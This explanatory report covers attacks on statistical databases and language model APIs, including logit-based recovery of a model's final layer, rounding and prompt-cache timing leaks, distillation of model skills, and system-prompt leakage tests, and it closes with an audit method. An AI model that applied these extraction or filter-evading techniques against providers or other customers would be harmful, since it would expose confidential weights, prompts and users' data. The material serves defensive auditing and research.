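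Developers still have reasons to keep prompts confidential. A prompt may list exceptions to a model's refusal rules, and Zheng, Wu and colleagues warn that attackers could use these to plan ways around its safeguards. This is a good reason not to publish every safety rule, although users can discover some by experiment. Companies may also worry that competitors will copy prompts that took a lot of work to write. Patsakis and colleagues found extensive shared wording in only a few pairs of products, one of which was an open-source program and its public offshoot, so there is little sign that such copying is common. Either concern can justify keeping a prompt private, but the developer should still write it assuming that users will eventually read it.

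## Noise, rounding and timing

Trackers and the row-space test both depend on exact answers. If every answer is slightly wrong, the padding no longer cancels completely, and the error left over may be larger than the secret. A database owner can therefore answer every question and rely on the errors to protect the secret. Choosing the errors is hard because they must spoil a tracker, leave ordinary statistics usable and not disappear when a user averages many answers.

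Fresh random noise doesn't meet the last condition, as the tests of Caliber showed. The owner could instead round each answer by an amount that depends only on the data, so that a repeated question always gets the same reply. But Denning (1980) notes in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* that users can sometimes defeat this rounding too, with trackers, by adding dummy records or by comparing the answers to several questions.

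### Random sample queries

Denning proposed computing each statistic from a random sample of the query set, which is the set of records that match the user's question. The system keeps each matching record with probability p, using a function of the question and the record to decide. Repeating a question therefore always gives the same sample, but two questions with almost identical query sets get unrelated samples. The user still chooses the condition but no longer controls exactly which records the answer covers, and every tracker depends on that control.

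For a group of n_C records, the typical relative error in the group's estimated size is

√[(1 − p) / (p × n_C)]

With p = 0.9375, the system keeps 15 out of 16 records. The typical error is then 2.6% for a group of 100 and 1.2% for a group of 500, which is good enough for most statistics. But a tracker subtracts one large count from another to find a difference of one person, and the typical error in a count of 500 is about six people.

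Denning tried 50 random trackers on each of three simulated databases. The average error in the estimated frequency was 2.2 times the true value in a database of 100 records and 7.6 times in a database of 1,000. Larger databases gave more accurate statistics, but their absolute errors were larger, which made the tracker results worse.

Users can still average away the errors by rewording a question. "Male and over 50" matches the same people as "male and over 50, or male and pregnant", but the system draws a different sample for each. By Denning's estimate, finding the size of a group to within one record takes about

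15 × n_C × (1 − p) / p

such rewordings. For a group of 100, that means about 100 questions if p is 0.9375 and over 1,500 if p is 0.5. Denning considered numbers like these large enough to stop someone typing questions by hand, but thought a computer might manage it. Very small groups also need a size limit, since a high p usually puts every member in the sample.

### How much noise a database needs

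In 2003, Dinur and Nissim proved a limit that applies to any method of adding noise. Suppose a database records whether each of n people has a disease. A user can ask how many people in any subset have it, and each answer is off by at most E. The user then looks for a list of n yes-or-no values that fits every answer to within E.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains why such a list has to be close to the truth. Suppose n = 10,000 and E = 500, and a candidate list marks 1,200 ill people as healthy. One of the possible questions covers exactly those 1,200 people. The true count is 1,200 and the candidate's count is 0, so no reported answer can be within 500 of both. A candidate that fits every answer can therefore mark at most 1,000 ill people as healthy and, by the same argument, at most 1,000 healthy people as ill, so it is right about at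 least 80% of the database.

In general, the surviving candidate is wrong about at most 4E people. But this version takes 2^n questions, and for 10,000 people that number has more than 3,000 digits.

Dinur and Nissim's second result requires a number of random questions that grows only in proportion to n. If a candidate is wrong about m people, its count for a random half of the database is typically off by at least √m / 2, because its mistakes in the two directions rarely cancel exactly. For m = 2,000, this is about 22 people. Enough random questions would rule the candidate out if the answers were accurate to within a few people, but not if they were off by several hundred. Linear programming, a standard method, finds a suitable list efficiently by first allowing values between 0 and 1 and then rounding them.

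The number of people the user gets wrong is now at most proportional to E², so E must be at least of order √n to protect most of the records from this attack. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, or 1% of the database. If every answer were accurate to within 10 people, the user would make at most 100 times some constant mistakes, and would probably recover nearly everyone's status.

By this standard, Denning's samples offer moderate protection. For a group of 5,000 in the same database, the typical error in a count is 71 people with p = 0.5 and 18 with p = 0.9375. The first error is close to √n and the second is well below it, but the comparison is rough because the constant is unknown.

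Reconstruction also works in practice. In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) used it successfully against Diffix, a commercial system for answering statistical queries, in a bug bounty run by its developer, Aircloak. They ran the production software on a real dataset in a test environment. Diffix was vulnerable because it gave an unlimited number of highly accurate answers. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues report that a larger demonstration by the US Census Bureau in 2018 led the bureau to adopt stronger protection for the 2020 census.

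Adding enough noise to prevent reconstruction doesn't guarantee privacy. A data owner could pick half the records at random, answer every question from those, and scale up the results. Nobody could recover 75% of the secrets, because half of them would no longer affect any answer. But the answers might still reveal everything about the people in the chosen half.

### Differential privacy

Reconstruction attacks led researchers to a stricter standard, differential privacy. Dwork and Smith (2009), in *Differential Privacy for Statistics*, define it by comparing two databases, x and x′, that differ only in whether they include one particular person. A randomised method K of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

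Pr[K(x) is in S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(x′) is in S]

With ε = 0.1, including someone in the database makes any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. This bound holds regardless of what else the user knows or how much computing power they have.

To achieve this, the owner adds random noise in proportion to the answer's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's record can change the answer. A count has a sensitivity of 1, and the noise usually added to it has a standard deviation of √2 / ε, or about 14 people when ε is 0.1. The noise is the same size for a town as for a whole country, so the relative error shrinks as the database grows.

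If each answer is ε-differentially private, q answers together are qε-differentially private, even when the user chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Repeating a question to average out the noise therefore uses up more of the privacy budget each time. An owner who wanted a total ε of 1 over 10,000 questions could allow only 0.0001 for each. The noise in each count would then have a standard deviation of about 14,000, which is more than the 10,000 people in the database.

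A slightly relaxed definition of differential privacy often needs less noise. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* describes a version whose errors match the minimum needed to resist known attacks, though no version can give an unlimited number of accurate answers.

### What transfers to a model

Differential privacy protects one person's record, but a model's final layer affects every answer. In an example from Dwork and Smith, a user knows that a certain woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A database that gives the average reveals her height to that user, whether or not it includes her. Differential privacy limits the extra risk from joining a database, but deliberately lets users learn facts about the population.

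The final layer is more like the average than like one woman's record. To hide it under the same definition, a provider would have to give almost the same answers whichever model it was running, so customers would have no reason to pay for a better one.

Treating each weight as a separate record doesn't help much, because a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for a group of k records. LLaMA 7B's final layer has about 131 million weights. Even if ε were one in a million for each weight, the guarantee for the whole layer would allow an outcome's probability to change by a factor of exp(131), which is no protection.

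Whether a level of noise is safe depends on how many answers a customer can collect. Fixing the noise for each prompt stops customers from averaging it away by repeating the prompt, but they can still combine answers to thousands of different prompts, which all pass through the same final layer.

### Tests of noise on logits

Carlini and colleagues ran preliminary tests of noise as a defence against their attack. They simulated a provider that adds random noise to the logits and reuses the same noise when a customer repeats a prompt. They then recovered the final layer of GPT-2, ada and babbage from the noisy logits at different noise levels. They compared the GPT-2 results with the true weights, and the ada and babbage results with the weights they had recovered without noise.

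They concluded that enough noise would prevent the attack but could make a model less useful. The tests measured only the error in the recovered layer, not how much noise customers would tolerate.

Adding noise to the logits could greatly distort the model's output. If the noise on each logit has a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the difference between two logits has a standard deviation of √2. A change of this size multiplies or divides the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities by about 4. In the toy model, "yes" is normally 2.7 times as likely as "no". With the noise, it could easily become 11 times as likely, or only 0.7 times as likely, which would make "no" the top answer. A provider could leave the text unchanged by adding noise only to the logprobs it displays, but this would mislead customers who use logprobs to judge the model's confidence.

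Rounding the model's weights is not a substitute for noise. Companies often store weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory, which changes the logits slightly. Carlini and colleagues tried both formats on LLaMA 7B and found the same hidden dimension with the same number of queries, as expected, because rounding the weights doesn't change the number of columns in the final layer.

### A constant that rounding reveals

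Rounding can expose the common level of the logits, which exact answers would hide. Chen and Gong found that a user who can set logit biases may be able to detect this level just from which token the model chooses.

The leak comes from how computers store numbers. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so larger numbers have wider gaps between them. Neighbouring numbers are about 0.0000019 apart between 16 and 32, and about 0.0000038 apart between 32 and 64.

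Chen and Gong compare a model that assigns two tokens the logits (30, 28) with one that assigns them (29.875, 27.875). Both logits are 0.125 lower in the second model, so the two models give the same probabilities. Suppose a user adds 2 to the first token's logit and very slightly more than 4 to the second's.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 30 and 28 | 29.875 and 27.875 |
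| Exact sums after the biases | 32 and 32.0000014 | 31.875 and 31.8750014 |
| Sums after rounding | 32 and 32 | 31.875 and 31.8750019 |
| Chosen token | First, if it has priority in a tie | Second |

In exact arithmetic, the second token would win by 0.0000014 in both models. The first model's sums have reached 32, where representable numbers are too far apart to record such a small lead, so the two tokens tie. The second model's sums are still below 32, where the spacing is fine enough for the second token to win. The choice of token therefore reveals which model produced it.

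The researchers tested the leak on 11 public models from seven families, ranging from 14 million to 4 billion parameters. For each model, they tried to recover the original logits of two tokens on 64 inputs. Their basic method assumes that the logits lie in a known range. This was true for 504 of the 704 inputs, and the method succeeded on all of them. On the other 200, it gave a wrong answer 103 times and no answer 97 times.

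A broader search, run on saved logits with biases limited to OpenAI's maximum of 100, recovered 632 of the 704 and gave no wrong answers. The 72 failures came from two models whose logits a bias of 100 could not reach, and larger biases recovered those too. The bias limit therefore provided some protection, but only for some models.

Chen and Gong also tested vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three widely used programs for running language models. They ran the servers themselves, with a small Qwen model, and recovered the logits for all 128 inputs on each program. This took an average of 118.5 requests per input.

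The common level matters mainly to someone reconstructing the final layer. In the experiment with the 512-token model, using only the differences between logits gave a layer that was off by about 0.19 per weight, because the differences leave out a component shared by every row. Including the common level reduced the error to about a millionth. About 98% of the experiment's cost was for finding the differences.

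None of these tests involved a commercial API, where the logits may be less stable because they can change slightly with the number of requests the computer processes together. In a test on two small models, increasing the batch from one request to four altered the recovered values for 15 of 16 inputs. Chen and Gong say it would take separate measurements to find out how common the leak is in real services.

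The fix is to subtract the largest logit before adding any bias. This turns both pairs in the example into (0, −2), so no later step can distinguish them. Most software already does this subtraction as part of softmax, to avoid numbers too large to store, but it doesn't help if the bias has already been added. In 38,968 comparisons between models whose logits differed only by a constant, the chosen tokens differed 2,578 times without the subtraction, the same 2,578 times when it came after the bias, and never when it came before.

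The fix hardly affects ordinary use. It changed none of the chosen tokens in 9,216 tests with random biases. When the researchers chose biases that nearly tied two tokens, it changed some of the 3,168 choices, but all 369 changes occurred where rounding had created a tie. The fix needs some care with other settings, such as repetition penalties, which can depend on the common level. It also can't undo rounding that has already changed the differences between logits.

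### An audit of prompt caches

NightVision used response times to estimate a model's depth. Response times can also reveal what kind of transformer a model is and, if the provider uses prompt caching, what other customers have asked.

A prompt cache stores some of the model's intermediate results. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses those results and processes only the rest of the prompt, so the first token of the reply arrives sooner. Suppose a law firm sends a long confidential contract to a model, and the provider shares one cache among all its customers. A competitor who has a copy of the contract could send it too, and a fast reply would suggest that someone else had recently done the same.

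Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, designed a statistical test for such sharing. They compared two sets of 250 response times. For the first set, one account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95%. For the second set, an account sent new random prompts, which no cache could contain.

Without caching, the two sets of response times should follow the same distribution. The researchers compared them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the shares of replies received by the same point in time. If 80% of the replies in the first set had arrived within 0.3 seconds but only 30% of those in the second, the gap at 0.3 seconds would be 0.5. The test converts the largest gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no caching.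 It needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which is useful when network delays are irregular.

Gu and colleagues required a p-value below one in 100 million, and an even lower one when they ran several tests on the same API. They ran the test first with a single account, then with two users in the same organisation, and then with two users in different organisations.

"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" reports caching at eight of 17 providers tested in September and October 2024. Seven of the eight shared a cache among all customers for at least one model.

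| Widest sharing found | Providers and models |
|---|---|
| All customers | Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate (Llama models); OpenAI and Azure (an embedding model) |
| One organisation | Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku); OpenAI (GPT-4o mini) |

The results for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini matched the companies' documentation, which supports the method. But a negative result doesn't prove that a provider has no cache. The test detected nothing at DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's replies included the number of tokens that came from its cache. Those counts showed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

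Response times also revealed part of a model's design. OpenAI had not disclosed the architecture of text-embedding-3-small, an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In transformers called encoders, every token draws information from the whole text, so a change at the end alters the intermediate results at the beginning, and the server can't reuse them. In a decoder, each token draws only on earlier ones, so the results for a shared beginning stay valid. OpenAI's model responded faster to texts that shared only a beginning with an earlier text, so it must be a decoder if it is a transformer.

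To check that the server wasn't just returning a stored embedding, Gu and colleagues changed the end of the text, and the embedding changed too. They also noticed that the numbers in fast replies to a repeated text differed from those in slow replies by about 0.0001 or less. They suspect that the cache stored its results with less precision. If so, someone could tell from the rounding alone, without timing the reply, that it had used the cache.

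They reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the sharing in its embedding model.

Gu and colleagues failed to reconstruct an unknown prompt token by token because they couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token, and a single wrong guess would have spoiled every guess after it. Repeating a measurement didn't help much, because the test prompt itself entered the cache.

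### Shared accounts

Most providers now separate the caches of different organisations or accounts, but companies that resell access can undo this protection. OpenRouter sells access to many providers' models through one interface. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) investigated whether OpenRouter's customers could share a cache because the provider treats them all as one account.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, tested 28 of the models listed on OpenRouter. For 12 of them, one account's requests could reuse results that another account had put in the cache. Those 12 carried about a third of the traffic the researchers considered. They also tested five open-source programs for relaying requests, and none kept customers' caches separate by default.

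The researchers relied mainly on the cached-token counts that an API reports for billing, which are more precise than timing. On one route, they recovered eight consecutive parts of a prompt they had planted under another account. This goes beyond Gu and colleagues' result, but it is far from recovering an unknown document, because the planted text carried only 16 bits of information.

Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep most of the savings from caching, because different users rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. Prompts from coding assistants share one more often, because these assistants put thousands of tokens of public instructions before each user's request. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest that customers share a cache for the public instructions and have separate caches for what follows. In their simulations, this raised costs by only 1.7% to 2.5% compared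 with full sharing.

### Why delays don't hide a cache hit

A provider could keep a shared cache and delay fast replies so that they look like slow ones. Gu and colleagues mention this option, which would still save computing time. But Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, found that delaying one reply isn't enough, because when the server skips work on one request, those queued behind it also finish earlier. On an otherwise idle server, reusing 1,024 cached tokens made all 16 requests in the queue finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner.

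An attacker can therefore learn about the cache from requests unrelated to the cached text. Sun and Xiao measured this with an "advantage", the share of cached texts correctly identified minus the share of uncached texts wrongly identified as cached. In tests on their own server, with recorded traffic at up to half its capacity, a single attempt had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. With several servers, the attack still worked only for longer texts.

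Random delays can hide the timing difference only if they are much longer than the time the cache saves, so customers would wait longer than they would without a cache. Noise of 20 milliseconds, which an earlier study had considered sufficient, left the advantage above 0.98. Reducing the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server required average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply, or 9 to 16 times the difference they were meant to hide.

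Sun and Xiao also proved that this conflict is unavoidable. Customers can't benefit from other people's cached text without being able to tell that it's there, because a faster reply would reveal it. With no leakage, only the provider can keep the savings. Sun and Xiao recommend a separate cache for each group of users who trust one another, with resellers passing on information about who is in each group.

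Separate caches protect customers from each other but don't stop them from learning the provider's secrets. Someone with a single account could have gathered the evidence about OpenAI's embedding model by comparing their own prompts. To prevent this, a provider would have to turn off caching or hide the time it saves, and Gu and colleagues leave each company to decide whether keeping an architectural detail secret is worth that.

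## Copying a model's behaviour without its weights

A language model gives its users the same behaviour that a competitor may want to copy, whereas a database can publish useful totals and still keep its records secret. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies this conflict between usefulness and security as a challenge for existing defences.

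Someone who wants only a model's behaviour can train a new model on its outputs, without recovering the final layer or the hidden dimension. Researchers call this distillation, and they call the original model the teacher and the new one the student. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) cites a 2015 paper by Hinton and colleagues for the idea, and notes that distillation can produce small, cheap models that perform well. It also explains that providers worry about APIs that return probabilities or reasoning because a competitor could acquire abilities that someone else paid to develop.

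In the simplest form of distillation, a developer saves the teacher's answers to many prompts and adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more probable. If the teacher's probabilities are visible, the student can learn from them too. For example, the toy model might answer only "yes", but its probabilities of 0.665 for "yes", 0.245 for "no" and 0.090 for "maybe" also show that "no" was a serious alternative.

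The usual measure of how far a student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p_i × ln(p_i / q_i)

The divergence is zero when the two lists match. A student that gives each of the three tokens a probability of one third has a divergence of 0.27. If training changes its probabilities to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the divergence falls by about 96%, to 0.009.

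### Teaching a small model school mathematics

Nie and colleagues tested how much of a skill a student model could learn from different kinds of output from a teacher model. To make the teacher, they trained Qwen3-0.6B on 7,473 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions with worked solutions. Its accuracy on test problems rose from 4.0% to 44.6%. The student started as Qwen3-0.6B without this training.

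The researchers measured the share of the teacher's private capability that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student's accuracy − 4.0%) / (44.6% − 4.0%)

A student with an accuracy of 24.3% would have recovered half. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| What the student learned from | Accuracy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, with no teacher | 7.4% | 8% |
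| The teacher's top-K scores on mathematics questions | 8.8% | 12% |
| All the teacher's logits on mathematics questions | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 solutions written by the teacher | 43.0% | 96% |
| Written solutions and logits | 45.7% | 103% |

The student learned very little from the top-K scores, since a student with no teacher recovered 8%. Hiding the other logits therefore protected against this kind of copying, but not against a student that learned from the teacher's written solutions, which any customer can request.

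The results were different for programming. Nie and colleagues trained a second teacher on short coding problems, which raised its success rate from 2% to 29%. Students recovered 46% of this improvement from the top 20 scores, 44% from all the logits and 100% from generated text. Hiding everything below the top 20 made no measurable difference, so a top-K rule that protects one skill may not protect another.

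### Close probabilities without the skill

The student trained on top-K scores for mathematics questions closed 98% of the divergence from its teacher, and the one trained on all the logits closed 99%, but they recovered only 12% and 56% of the skill. One reason is that the researchers measured the divergence on Wikipedia text, which requires little arithmetic. Another is that both students were trained on the teacher's predictions only for the text of the questions, not for partly written solutions, where the predictions determine the next step.

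Averaging divergence over all tokens can hide a missing skill even when the test text is mathematical. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, five of which are the results of calculations, and the final answer is right only if all five are. A teacher that gets each calculation right 85% of the time solves 0.85^5, or 44%, of the problems, while a student that gets each one right 60% of the time solves 8%. If the two models agree perfectly on the other 95 tokens, the average divergence is only about 0.007 per token. For comparison, the student with no teacher had an average divergence of 1.04 on Wikipedia text.

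Conversely, one student that learned from top-K scores on Wikipedia text had a larger divergence than the student with no teacher, but recovered 28% of the mathematical skill. Nie and colleagues found that this training method distorted the probabilities of unlikely tokens but preserved the teacher's first choice fairly well. In a related test, students trained this way agreed with the teacher's first choice 81% of the time, compared with 76% for a method that matched the probabilities more closely.

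These results come mainly from one small teacher, under conditions that favoured the student. An attacker rarely has the exact model from which a commercial model was trained, but may have it if the service is built on an open model. Nie and colleagues also tried a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters and a student with 0.6 billion. Training on top-K scores brought the student's probabilities no closer to the teacher's than training without a teacher did, and training on full logits closed only 8% of the gap. They did not test whether the smaller student acquired any skill.

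The "private" skill was also easy to acquire, because the teacher had learned it from a public set of problems. The experiment is good evidence that a student can learn more from text than from logits. It is much weaker evidence of how many answers someone would need to copy an ability that took a frontier laboratory years to develop.

### Learning from logit queries

Someone who used logits differently might learn more than the 56% result shows. A user who can get logits for any text could choose a likely token, add it to the text and ask again, which Nie and colleagues treat as equivalent to having the model generate an answer. Theory suggests that well-chosen queries could reveal a model's general behaviour, not just one skill.

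*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studies a very large table of logits. Each row stands for the opening of a text, such as "The bank raised". Each column stands for a continuation and a possible next token, such as "its rates because" and "inflation". Each entry is the logit the model gives that token after the opening and the continuation, minus the average logit over all tokens. A model has logit rank d if no such table has a rank above d.

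The softmax bottleneck limits the rank when the columns contain only single next tokens, but it doesn't explain a low rank in this larger table. The researchers still found that low-rank tables could closely approximate those from a wide range of open models. They could measure only parts of the full table, using up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations. The approximation error followed almost the same curve in smaller parts, which suggests that the pattern extends beyond what they measured.

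If the rank were exactly d, the rows for d suitable openings would determine all the others. Golowich, Liu and Shetty used the approximate version of this relationship to continue a text without sending it to the model. They combined the model's logits for unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense, and got coherent continuations. Like a tracker, this method uses answers the system gave to compute one it didn't give. They warn that it could get around filters that screen prompts, although it needs far more logits than current commercial APIs return.

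In their later proof, Golowich and colleagues assume that the learner can make logit queries, each of which submits any text and returns the logprob of every possible next token. Ordinary samples of the model's text would not be enough in the worst case, because even a model with a logit rank of two can contain a parity problem with noise, the kind of problem that Karchmer's theorem about detectors relies on.

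Their algorithm keeps a set of representative openings and a set of test continuations. It expresses the row for a new text as a combination of the representative rows, then checks the result on fresh continuations. If a check fails on a continuation, the algorithm adds that continuation to the test set and starts again. Each failure reveals a direction the earlier tests missed, so if the rank is d, there can be only about d failures at each position in the text. Once the checks pass, the learner has a program that generates text with nearly the same probabilities as the original model.

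The algorithm's running time and number of queries grow no faster than a fixed power of the rank, the vocabulary size and the text length. That makes it efficient in theory, but it could still need a very large number of queries for a commercial model.

The guarantee also requires the approximation error to fall at least as fast as 1 / d^C, where d is the rank and C is some large enough constant. On OLMo2-1B, an open model, the measured error fell at about 1 / d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires multiplying the rank by 1,024. If C were 2, multiplying it by about 1.4 would be enough. A simplified version of the algorithm did learn to imitate a story-writing model with 8 million parameters. Its stories were readable but odd. In one, for example, a baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper".

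Commercial APIs are far from meeting these conditions. A top-20 rule hides nearly all of the list that the theorem assumes each query returns, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 return no logprobs. Claude Fable 5.2 also rejects requests that supply the beginning of its answer, so a user can't freely choose the text it continues. The theorem is better read as a warning about what full logits could reveal than as an attack on current services.

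### The dispute over Chinese models

Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. According to Lawfare, in February Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. OpenAI made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House took up the complaint in April.

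On September 8, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but they object to the scale of these campaigns, the use of intermediaries to get around regional restrictions, and breaches of the American companies' terms of use.

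China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a neutral and common technique, said some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. In the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) complain that the advisory gave no evidence.

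The advisory lists the models and skills that each company allegedly targeted, but some of the details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek collected data from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The broader accusation may still be true, but this error is a reason for caution about the specifics.

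A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found independent evidence that Chinese developers use the outputs of American models. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used them to build 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to develop competing models.

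It is harder to establish how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The number of tokens collected doesn't show how much the student models improved. Measuring that would require comparing models trained with and without the distilled data. Nie and colleagues did this on a small scale, but neither government has published such a comparison.

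### What hiding logprobs protects

Hiding logprobs and removing logit bias protect information about a model's internals, particularly its final layer, and rule out any learning algorithm that needs full lists of logits. But these measures do little to stop someone from copying a skill that the model displays in its text. In the mathematics experiment, adding logits to the written solutions raised the student's accuracy only from 43.0% to 45.7%, so a copier without them would have lost very little. The US accusations also support this, since many of the models in the advisory are versions of Claude, which apparently returns no logprobs. Any copying from them must therefore have relied on text.

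Providers have therefore started to restrict the text too, for example by replacing a model's reasoning with a summary. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, trained students on such summaries from commercial models and found that they still gained some ability. A provider can go further and alter the answers to make them less useful for training, but the student's developer can respond by concentrating on the most useful ones. If v measures how much an example helps the student, the best response in their theory is to give it a weight proportional to

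exp(η × v)

where η sets how selective the student is. With η = 1, an example with a value of 2 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a value of 0.

Weighting the examples made existing defences look much weaker. On two sets of mathematics problems, students that did so were about 50% more accurate, in relative terms, than students that treated all examples equally. Allouah and colleagues also designed a faster defence. It compares the teacher with a small stand-in for the student, and makes the teacher less likely to produce text to which the stand-in assigns a much lower probability than the teacher does. On GSM8K, generation with this defence took about 1.6 times as long as normal, compared with 2.9 times for the leading alternative. They still concluded that strong distillation is difficult to stop.

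The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers, which has the same drawback for honest customers as Caliber's noise. They also recommend looking for unusual patterns of use and sharing information between companies. Anthropic's figures imply an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so the campaign might not have stood out in any one account.

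## How to audit an API

Customers can always learn about a model from the text they pay for. An audit measures what else they could learn, which API features would reveal it, and how much it would cost them. A provider or an outside examiner can base an audit on published research and on ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European security standard.

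### Outputs, settings and secrets

The auditor starts by listing everything a customer can see or change. ETSI requires companies to keep an inventory of their AI assets and how these depend on one another, and to reassess security risks whenever they add or change a setting.

A provider's reference page is a good place to start, but it leaves out the wording of error messages and side channels such as response times and packet sizes. The last digits of a number might also reveal information, as Gu and colleagues suspected was the case with cached embeddings. An auditor inside the company can find these signals in the server software, while an outside examiner has to record complete replies and look for anything that varies.

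The auditor then names each secret and decides what would count as a compromise. These definitions need to be specific enough to test, such as "the hidden dimension to within 10%" rather than "the model's internals".

Each secret needs its own test, because protecting one may not protect a similar-sounding one. Liu and colleagues proved that keeping users from telling whether a text was in the training data doesn't necessarily keep them from making the model reproduce it. For example, a model might reproduce a famous passage about as readily with or without a particular copy in its training data. Users then can't tell whether that copy was there, but they can still extract the passage.

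### From 4,096 combinations to two

Suppose a company's API has twelve features:

- the generated text, the stop reason and a summary of the model's reasoning
- token counts, counts of cached tokens and response times
- a category for each refusal
- a temperature setting, a setting that restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, and several answers per prompt
- logprobs for the top five tokens
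- logit bias

The company doesn't allow logprobs and logit bias in the same request, a ban that Carlini and colleagues proposed.

Twelve features form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs and 2^12 = 4,096 subsets. The ban on combining logprobs with logit bias rules out 1,024 subsets, which leaves 3,072. Testing each of these against eight secrets would take 24,576 tests.

A customer can ignore a feature or leave it at its default, so anyone who can learn a secret from a few features can also learn it from a larger set that includes them. The auditor therefore needs to test only the largest permitted sets, meaning those to which the rules don't allow another feature to be added. Here there are two such sets, one with every feature except logit bias and one with every feature except logprobs.

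Each further ban on a separate pair of features doubles the number of sets, so three such bans would give eight. The worst-case rules for twelve features would give 924 sets, the number of ways to choose six of the twelve.

Defences such as random noise don't count as features, because removing them can add information. The auditor should leave them on unless customers can turn them off.

The shortcut also applies to the information available, not to any particular method of extracting it. For example, an auditor who tried only Carlini and colleagues' five-logit method would have underestimated the leak, because their four-logit method was more precise.

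If an API bans combining two sets of features in one request, a customer can still use them in separate requests. If the payroll system had answered its two questions in separate modes, subtracting one total from the other would still have revealed the department head's pay. The auditor therefore also needs to test a history that includes both kinds of request.

This adds only one test per secret. Extra answers can't take information away, so a single joint test can cover both sets and as many requests as a customer could make. The auditor now has three tests for each of the eight secrets, or 24 instead of 24,576, although each test may involve several methods.

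### Measurements on a model with known secrets

If a test fails to recover a secret model's internals, the API may be safe or the test may not work. To find out which, the auditor can serve an open-weight model behind the same interface, with the same rules and software, and compare the recovered values with the true ones. Carlini and colleagues checked their method on six open models, and Ellis and colleagues used 32. Liu and colleagues chose open models to control exactly how many token probabilities an attacker would see.

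The auditor also needs to know how well someone could do without the API. Liu and colleagues compared their target model with a second language model that could only guess a passage from the words before it. For many ten-token passages, guessing would have taken about 1,000 attempts, while the target would have produced the passage almost at once. They also found that models could reproduce some passages that were not in their training data, so reproducing a text doesn't prove that a company trained on it.

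An auditor can calculate the leak when a secret has a suitable mathematical structure. The rank of a table of logits gives the hidden dimension, and the size of the identified set shows how much a top-K rule leaves uncertain at one position. For a system prompt, the auditor can plant a secret and look for it in the replies. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tested 363 models this way, using a random code of 16 letters and digits as the secret. There are about 5 × 10^28 such codes, so a model had almost no chance of guessing the right one, and nobody had to judge whether a reply counted as a leak. But the test missed codes that a model disclosed only in part or in disguised form. A model might also be less likely to disclose a password or a medical record than a meaningless code.

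An audit should estimate how much money and time each successful method takes. Carlini and colleagues counted tokens, which determine the bill, and queries, which determine how long an attack takes under a rate limit. For example, a method that needs 60 million queries would take about 42 days on one account limited to 1,000 queries a minute, but less than a day on 50 such accounts.

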